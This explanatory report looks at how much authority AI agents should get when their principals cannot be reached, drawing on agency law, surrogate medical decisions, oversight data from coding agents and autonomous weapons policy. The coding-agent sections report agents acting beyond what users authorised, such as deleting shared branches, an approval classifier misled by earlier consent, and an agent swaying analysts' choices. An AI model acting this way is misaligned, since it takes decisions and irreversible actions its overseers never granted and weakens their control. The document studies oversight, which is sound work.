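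This standard is stricter than Christiano's definition of alignment, which an agent can meet while badly misreading its principal. Under this standard, an honest but unreasonable guess gives the agent no authority. The standard also doesn't depend on how things turn out, unlike approval after the fact.

It doesn't fully settle the case of the pumps. Disconnecting the pump server would serve the administrator's objective of keeping patients safe, but she may have kept the trigger narrow on purpose. The older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) addressed emergencies directly. If something unforeseen happened that the instructions didn't cover, and the agent couldn't practicably contact the principal, the agent could do what it reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests entrusted to it.

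English law has a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, which developed from cases about ships' captains and carriers of goods. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a trader had sent tomatoes from Jersey to Covent Garden market in London, by ship to Weymouth and then by rail. Bad weather delayed the ship by three days, and because the railway's staff were on strike, unloading took another two. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad. The railway company doubted that the rest would still be saleable in London, so it sold them locally without contacting the trader. The Court of Appeal held the company liable. To justify the sale, the company had to show that it was necessary and that it couldn't practically have obtained the trader's instructions in time, but it could have contacted him as soon as the ship arrived.

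Selling the tomatoes may well have been sensible, but the company had waited until there was no time to ask. The same reasoning should apply to the hospital agent. If it noticed a suspicious login at half past two and told nobody, it can't fairly argue at three that it had only 60 seconds.

An agent who can't reach the principal still needs other grounds for acting in their place. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm was holding furs for a merchant in Bucharest when the German occupation of Romania cut off contact with him. The firm sold the furs while prices were rising. The judge ruled against it because the furs would have kept in storage and the firm hadn't acted in good faith for the owner's benefit. Motive therefore matters in law, as it does in Christiano's definition, but courts also require that the act be necessary. These conditions seem just as suitable for software, although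 a court would hold the hospital or the supplier responsible for an AI system's actions because the system isn't a legal person.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Doctors regularly need decisions from patients who are unconscious or too ill to make them, and living wills seldom settle the matter. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for the patient. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two widely recognised standards for these decisions. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate makes the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever most benefits the patient overall.

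Substituted judgment works only if surrogates know what patients would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that tested this. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies collected 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates across 151 scenarios. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

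Later evidence is similar. Across the dementia studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. But one of those studies found that surrogates predicted better if they had discussed the patient's preferences, so the pooled result may hide the benefit of some conversations.

An accuracy of 68% is more impressive when patients' choices vary more. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested surrogates' predictions in emergencies where doctors have little time. In one scenario, the patient could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly in 96% of 200 patient-surrogate pairs. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been more accurate.

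The study used a statistic called kappa to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Since 97.5% of surrogates also said yes, chance alone would produce agreement in about 95.1% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 in a scenario about joining one kind of clinical trial, so surrogates there were "no more reliable than chance." *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in applying that description to surrogates in general.

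Some of these errors resemble the agent's misreading of θ, and others are closer to its bias. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that even surrogates who understand the patient's wishes may go wrong because their own attitudes to risk differ from the patient's. Other surrogates may not be attempting substituted judgment at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Better information about the patient's wishes would change those surrogates' decisions little.

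### Replacing the relative with a prediction

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three authors, tested whether a simple rule could predict a patient's wishes as well as people who knew the patient. The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates are usually right 68% of the time, and probably did better here because the scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so the surrogates' personal knowledge did not measurably improve accuracy in these cases.

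In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would also use characteristics such as age, sex and religion. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the common objection that decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not statistics about similar people. Rid, Wendler and colleagues have since proposed a personalised version, in which a language model would learn from the patient's writings and records.

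*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar prototype, using somewhat different machine-learning methods, achieved an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, roughly as good as a typical surrogate. Two of the prototype's developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised proposal. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* cites a figure of about 70% for GPT-4, an older language model, though this was for patients' average choices, which are easier to predict than an individual's.

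Earp and colleagues also point to more encouraging results outside medicine. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to language models. The models predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. Current models may do better than these prototypes, but they can't predict a settled preference that a patient doesn't have.

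*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital has adopted a predictor for real decisions in the 18 years since the idea appeared. One obstacle is that nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants now. Researchers have to ask healthy people hypothetical questions instead, and those people may choose differently when they are ill.

### A principal who will wake up

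Unlike most of these patients, the administrator will be able to decide in 20 minutes. Her agent can also test its predictions. Every week, it could describe an imaginary attack, record what it expects her to say, and let her take her time answering. After a year, it would have about 50 comparisons, and she would have learned something about her own priorities.

Her recovery also limits what the agent should decide for her. In *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a Canadian surgeon performing a caesarean section found tumours in the wall of the patient's womb and tied her fallopian tubes, because another pregnancy could have been dangerous. The court held the surgeon liable because the danger wasn't immediate and the patient could have decided for herself after she woke up. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 similarly requires anyone deciding in a person's best interests to consider whether the person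 is likely to regain the ability to decide, and when.

The hospital agent should therefore separate what has to happen within 60 seconds from what can wait 20 minutes. It has to disconnect the pump server right away, but wiping the server, reporting the intruder to the police and telling patients' families can wait, however confident the agent is about what the administrator would say.

### Delegating by stating a purpose

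Armies have long delegated decisions to officers who can't call headquarters. Under mission command, which developed from nineteenth-century Prussian practice, a commander explains what a unit should achieve and why, and leaves most of the method to the people on the spot. For example, a commander might order an officer to hold a bridge until noon so that a convoy can cross. If the convoy crosses somewhere else at ten, the officer can see that there is no reason to stay. An officer who had been told only to hold the bridge until noon might stay and lose soldiers unnecessarily.

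The administrator could likewise tell her agent, "Keep patients safe first and protect the records second." This instruction covers the infusion pumps, although she had never thought of them. But the agent couldn't tell from it how many records are worth ten minutes without heart monitors, so it would still need limits and some knowledge of how she makes such trade-offs. Officers learn how their commanders make them by training together.

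American administrative law has a comparable requirement that Congress provide an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency's decisions when it delegates power to that agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests treating AI systems in a similar way when they help govern AI. Courts often can't judge whether an expert agency made the best decision, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it composed afterwards. The hospital agent could record its reasons as it acts, which would take very little time. However, an AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the record would be useful evidence of its motives but not proof.

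### Predicting a choice without the right to make it

A person may predict another's choice perfectly and still have no right to make it. A woman married for 40 years may know exactly how her husband will vote, but she can't cast his vote. On this view, even a predictor that is right 99% of the time has no authority over a patient's treatment or a hospital's network.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to do what the patient would have decided. Better data can help answer the factual question, but it can't establish the moral claim or determine who should act on it.

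One reply is that the principal can grant the authority herself. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. A husband can't transfer his vote this way, but an administrator can delegate much of her job. Accuracy then matters because it determines how well the agent uses its authority. This reply is convincing when the principal knew roughly what she was granting, but it doesn't justify decisions by an agent she never authorised.

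Another reply is that if the agent leaves the pumps alone, the intruder sets the doses. This is a strong argument for a minimal intervention when harm is imminent, much like the argument behind agency of necessity. It does not justify making decisions that can wait.

People may also care who decides as much as what the decision is. A patient might prefer her daughter's mistaken choice to a computer's correct one, perhaps because she trusts her daughter or wants her to have a say. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 of whom supported the use of predictors. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The patients, whose treatment it is, might disagree. An agent trying to do what its principal wants has to include her wishes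 about who decides. If the administrator would insist on making a decision herself and the decision can wait, the agent should leave it to her even if it is 99% sure of her answer.

Keeping a person formally in charge doesn't fully solve the problem. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. Suppose a hospital's predictor reports a 90% chance that a patient would refuse surgery, and his exhausted daughter signs the form because she can't think of a reason to disagree. The predictor then has most of the real authority, even though the daughter formally made the decision. The same can happen when an administrator approves whatever her agent recommends, or when a classifier approves an agent's actions on the user's behalf.

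The administrator could at least grant this authority explicitly before she goes to bed: "If an attack isn't covered by my instructions and I can't answer in time, disconnect only what you must to keep patients safe. Call me while you do it, and leave the rest to me." This would allow the agent to disconnect the pump server tonight, but not to wipe it, even if the agent correctly predicts that she will order the wipe at half past three.

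## What deployed AI agents show about approval and oversight

Programmers already give AI agents broad permission and then stop watching them. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then edits files and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. The fullest data on how people supervise such agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the findings. A mistake in a program usually does less harm than a mistake in a hospital, but a coding agent can also act faster than its user can judge its actions.

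### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from other companies' software, where they could examine only single actions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude classified the interactions.

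A "turn" lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. It didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause of the rise. Users may also have become more willing to let Claude work longer on its own.

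In 45 seconds, an agent can do more than a person can check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If a 45-second turn contained ten actions, a user who checked each one as it happened would have 4.5 seconds per action. Claude also wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

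At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

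Claude also stopped to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. This pattern suggests that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

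### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight. They have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. They also interrupt more often, and one would expect them to interrupt less if they had lost interest.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less convincing. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although some corrections may have done so. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more steering however closely they watch. The figures are good evidence that these users still take part, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions users miss.

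Human supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In other companies' software, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement.

Monitoring an agent works well when people can undo its mistakes. Programmers can usually test code before they release it and restore an earlier version if it fails. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Claude judged only 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Interrupting the agent after such an action does not reverse it. Even an administrator watching a live feed of the hospital's network might not stop the agent in time, because it could disconnect a ward in a few seconds.

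Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, since this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from the absence of such a requirement, but its later evidence on approvals supports the argument.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

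A high acceptance rate could mean that nearly all the proposals were good or that nobody read them. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, then

acceptance rate = (1 − *b*) × (chance of accepting a good one) + *b* × (chance of accepting a bad one)

Suppose 3% of the actions an agent proposes are bad. A careful user who rejects exactly the bad ones has an acceptance rate of 97%. A user who reads nothing and rejects 3% of actions at random has the same acceptance rate, but stops only 3% of the bad actions on average.

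Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This is consistent with users reading plans but skimming permission prompts, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A planted error can separate good proposals from unread ones. Anthropic reported a study in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

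| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue probably played a part. But it can't be the main explanation, because testers missed about 83% while still fresh. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger, which rest would do little to fix. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with their own database at risk might well read more carefully.

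Careful reading doesn't guarantee an independent decision either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a policy with help from a coding agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's preference shifted their final policy recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points, but chance could plausibly explain a difference of that size.

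Both options were defensible, so the analysts didn't necessarily make any mistakes. The result matters for intent alignment because the agent partly created the preferences it was supposed to serve. If the administrator has no settled view and agrees when the hospital agent recommends cutting the network, the agent may learn little from her answer beyond what it already favoured.

### An automated approver

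Auto mode hands most approvals to a second AI model, called the classifier, so the user delegates the judgment of what to approve as well as the work itself. Anthropic made it the default for several of its subscription plans in August. The product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

The March account describes how an action gets through:

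1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do narrow kinds of action that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.
4. In its first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would allow the action, the action goes ahead.
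5. If it would block the action, a second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
6. After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return control to the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

The classifier checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. An action isn't authorised just because it helps with the user's goal. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a wrong decision.

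Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. In a session with 1,000 harmless actions, needless blocks would fall from about 85 to about four.

The second stage also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude was "overeager", meaning it tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. Because the sample is small, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

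The 89% success rate in August came from a test with clearly dangerous planted commands. An overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic has solved this problem. Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who choose auto mode may do different work.

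Auto mode seems safer than the way most people use permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. It is less clear whether auto mode is better than review by a careful expert. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks each action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When an earlier yes doesn't cover this act

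In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It found what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence" and didn't check whether the approval covered everything the action would affect.

In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, which a programmer may keep on their own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. Claude listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Auto mode should block this command, because the request was vague and deleting the branches was destructive and irreversible.

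An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. Suppose the administrator let her agent disconnect the billing office on Tuesday, and on Friday the agent is about to disconnect intensive care. Tuesday's approval is evidence that she sometimes accepts disconnections, but she has never considered this one.

An overeager agent can be fully intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, since Anthropic describes it as understanding the user's goal and trying to help. Better motives therefore wouldn't fix the problem, which is that the agent has exceeded its authority. Agency law treats that as a separate question from whether the agent meant well.

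The classifier's instructions are already strict. They treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording them further, but every version it tried did more harm than good. It also tested a classifier that saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages. That version missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Ordinary software can check a payment mandate because the limits are numbers and lists, but an instruction such as "clean up" requires interpretation.

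A similar classifier could make the hospital agent fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the agent's only instruction is to keep patients safe, and it tries to cut the network. The classifier could reasonably block this, because nobody has authorised such a drastic act on a system the whole hospital shares. After three blocked attempts, control would return to an administrator who is asleep. A programmer would lose some time to this delay, but in the hospital it would let the ransomware keep spreading through the network.

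The administrator's standing instruction solves this for ransomware because it names the act and the conditions. Her bedtime permission to "disconnect only what you must" is harder to apply. The classifier would have to recognise that it covers disconnecting the pump server but not wiping it, and most of the classifier's errors came from distinctions of this kind. She could make it easier to rule out wiping by reserving that decision for herself. Anthropic lets users do this in Claude Code by listing actions it must always ask about, whichever mode it is in.

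### Too hard to understand or too fast to follow

People who approve actions blindly may not understand the request, or they may understand it but have too little time to decide. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these problems in *RELIC*. They built a system in which teams of AI agents develop software and write rules for working together, then compared two ways for a person to take part.

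In one version, the person had an AI "secretary" but still saw the agents' tasks, reviews and rules directly. In the other, the secretary summarised all this and raised only what needed attention, with the details available on request. Four members of the research team who hadn't helped design the system tried both and found the second consistently easier to follow. But while they were reading or thinking, the other agents kept working, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled a question before the person answered.

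Du and colleagues call the first problem "representation mismatch" and the second "temporal mismatch". Their evidence is only impressions from four colleagues, so it can't show how often either problem occurs. The distinction is still useful because it explains why better summaries can solve the first problem and still leave the person too slow.

Suppose the administrator spends five of her 20 minutes waking up and learning of the attack, ten understanding it and five deciding. An excellent summary might reduce the ten minutes to one, cutting her total to 11. That would be fast enough for a decision with a 15-minute window, but not for one with a 60-second window.

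Volume can cause the same trouble, as with the administrator's 40 alerts an hour. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions far faster than a person can properly check them, approval becomes a formality and people rely on superficial signals. This is a conceptual argument without an experiment, but Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report figures in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that suggest how large the gap can become. By August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic uses AI far more than most employers, so these figures are better read as an early warning than as typical.

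People can regain control by pausing the agents to give themselves time to think. This worked in the Relic trials, but it also limited the agents to human speed. If every important decision required a pause, the system would spend much of its time waiting. As fallbacks, Du and colleagues suggest making only irreversible actions wait, slowing some work down, setting deadlines for decisions, or letting another authorised member proceed after a time limit.

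### Whether supervising wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operators practise less and are less prepared when it fails. A programmer who spends a year approving an agent's code may no longer know the code well enough to spot a serious fault.

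They also describe a feedback loop that can form without any developer intending it. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it, which makes careful review even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's success in learning to judge search results doesn't show that they will adapt to overseeing agents. A search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act and may be several steps into a plan. They accept that better tools would help, but think employers also need to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

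Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper based on earlier research, with no new experiment. The testers' poor record with planted commands supports the claim that approval is often empty, and their worsening performance over a session fits the claim about fatigue. Neither result shows that people lose skills over months or years. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is slight evidence against a simple decline in skill. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

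Their practical proposals don't depend on the loop being real. An organisation could check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or plant known errors and count how many they catch. It could also ask people to record their own decision before they see the agent's, which might have made the analysts in the coin-flip trial more independent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an employer could use the same records to judge staff performance.

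Without tests like these, an organisation may not notice the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The administrator might have such a button on her phone. The drill that tests how quickly she replies at three in the morning could also show whether the button gives her effective control, if the right response is to stop the agent and the hospital records whether she opens the alert before she answers.

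## Human control over weapons that act in seconds

Many warships carry a weapon that can fire on its own while a sailor stands by to stop it, much like the administrator with the takeover button. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began to install in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without waiting for an order. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 17 seconds if it flies three times as fast.

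A weapon can be fully aligned with its commander's intent and still kill people unlawfully. Those people aren't its principals and haven't agreed to anything. The dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, is therefore partly about who is accountable for an attack.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013, the group asked what the British government meant by its promise that people would always control its weapons, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people who launch an attack would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, would have to take a positive step to start the attack, and would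 be accountable for the result.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" excludes control that is only nominal. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes explained in 2016 that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. An administrator who taps "yes" to every alert isn't really in control either.

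States have never agreed on a definition, and the phrase can refer to quite different arrangements:

| Form of control | What the person does | What it needs when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Says yes before the weapon fires | Enough time to understand and decide |
| Supervising with a veto | Watches, and can stop the weapon | Enough time to notice a mistake and react |
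| Setting limits beforehand | Chooses the targets, area and period in which it may fire | Limits that still suit the situation when it fires |

Requiring an operator's approval differs from giving the operator a veto mainly in what happens if the operator doesn't respond. A weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a supervised weapon, which the operator can veto, shoots. As the time to respond shrinks, supervising a weapon becomes more like relying on limits set beforehand, because the operator has no time to use the veto.

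### What the Pentagon requires

American policy avoids the word "control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The weapon must also complete its attack within a period and area that match the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

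Many people, including some officers, believe that the policy requires a person to approve each attack. In 2021, an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said so. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was "simply wrong". A decision that somebody made days earlier may provide the "appropriate" level of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities when it revised the directive that year.

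The directive makes an exception for defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. A weapon can skip this review if an operator supervises it, it targets only objects, and it defends a base or vehicle with people inside against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense's older wording likewise excluded "selecting humans as targets". The requirement for human judgment still applies to weapons that skip the review.

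The directive excludes cyber weapons, so a military version of the hospital agent could cut networks under whatever other rules its commanders had adopted.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text had apparently been published by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent this.

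*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes an attempt by the Senate armed services committee to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. The committee's draft would require supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system chose its targets. The House version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate's list would improve on an undefined phrase, but it doesn't specify how much time the operator must have, so a designer could satisfy much of it with a stop button that nobody has time to press.

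### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of human control that doesn't depend on a person pressing a button. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, people control what they do if their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a machine and the people around it.

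One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. If a commander would hold fire because of a school bus, a school bus should make the weapon hold fire too.

The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand the system's abilities and likely effects, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible.

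Tracking requires more than intent alignment. An agent that tries to spare a school bus but can't tell it from a truck is intent-aligned, yet it fails to track the commander's reasons. Tracing concerns the people rather than the machine, so an organisation with a perfectly accurate weapon could still fail it if nobody who deployed the weapon knew how it worked.

Neither condition says anything about when the person must think, so they leave open whether someone can exercise control hours or weeks ahead.

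### Control exercised in advance

The argument for setting a weapon's limits in advance is that people can reason more carefully when they have more time. A commander with a week to prepare can consult lawyers, study the area, and replay a 50-second attack slowly, as in Devitt's proposal for advance control directives. An operator seeing the same attack for the first time has only 50 seconds. The commander's limits may therefore reflect far more human reasoning than the operator's approval would. If the commander orders an anti-missile gun to ignore anything slower than an airliner, the gun responds to a moral reason each time it holds fire under that order. It also makes more sense to trace the outcome to the commander, who understood the gun and signed the order, than to a sailor who had no time to object.

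But the law of war requires judgments about a particular attack, and the facts can change after the commander has set the limits. A ferry may enter the area, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. The weapon can respond only to reasons that somebody has turned into something its sensors can detect or its software can interpret. Tracing is also harder, because a commander may understand the weapon in general without knowing that it would face a ferry. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A commander who signs an order could easily end up in that position.

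How strong the objection is depends on how many surprises could matter and how long the order stays in force. Suppose something that would change the commander's mind happens on average once every ten hours, at random. The probability that nothing of the kind happens within *t* hours is

e^(−t/10)

This is about 90% for an order that lasts one hour, but only 9% for one that lasts a day. The Red Cross's 2021 position follows similar reasoning. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) restates that position as saying that people need limits on how long, how widely and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates, and the ability to intervene in time.

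Control in advance can therefore meet both conditions for a gun that fires only at fast missiles over open water during a one-hour alert, because very little could happen in that hour to make the commander want to hold fire. It is much less convincing for a drone that spends a day searching a city for vehicles. Air defence should be one of the best uses of advance control, since the targets are machines and the time pressure is real, but two well-documented disasters show how it can fail.

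### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner was on its regular route to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system could fire automatically, but that day the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision himself. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

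The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Others told Rogers that the plane was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing steadily, and the plane's transponder was sending a civilian code. When somebody suggested it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The crew broadcast repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive.

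Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed the false reports on stress and on the crew, who had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. It also criticised the displays, which gave an aircraft's altitude without showing clearly whether it was rising or falling. The inquiry judged that Rogers had acted reasonably given what his crew told him.

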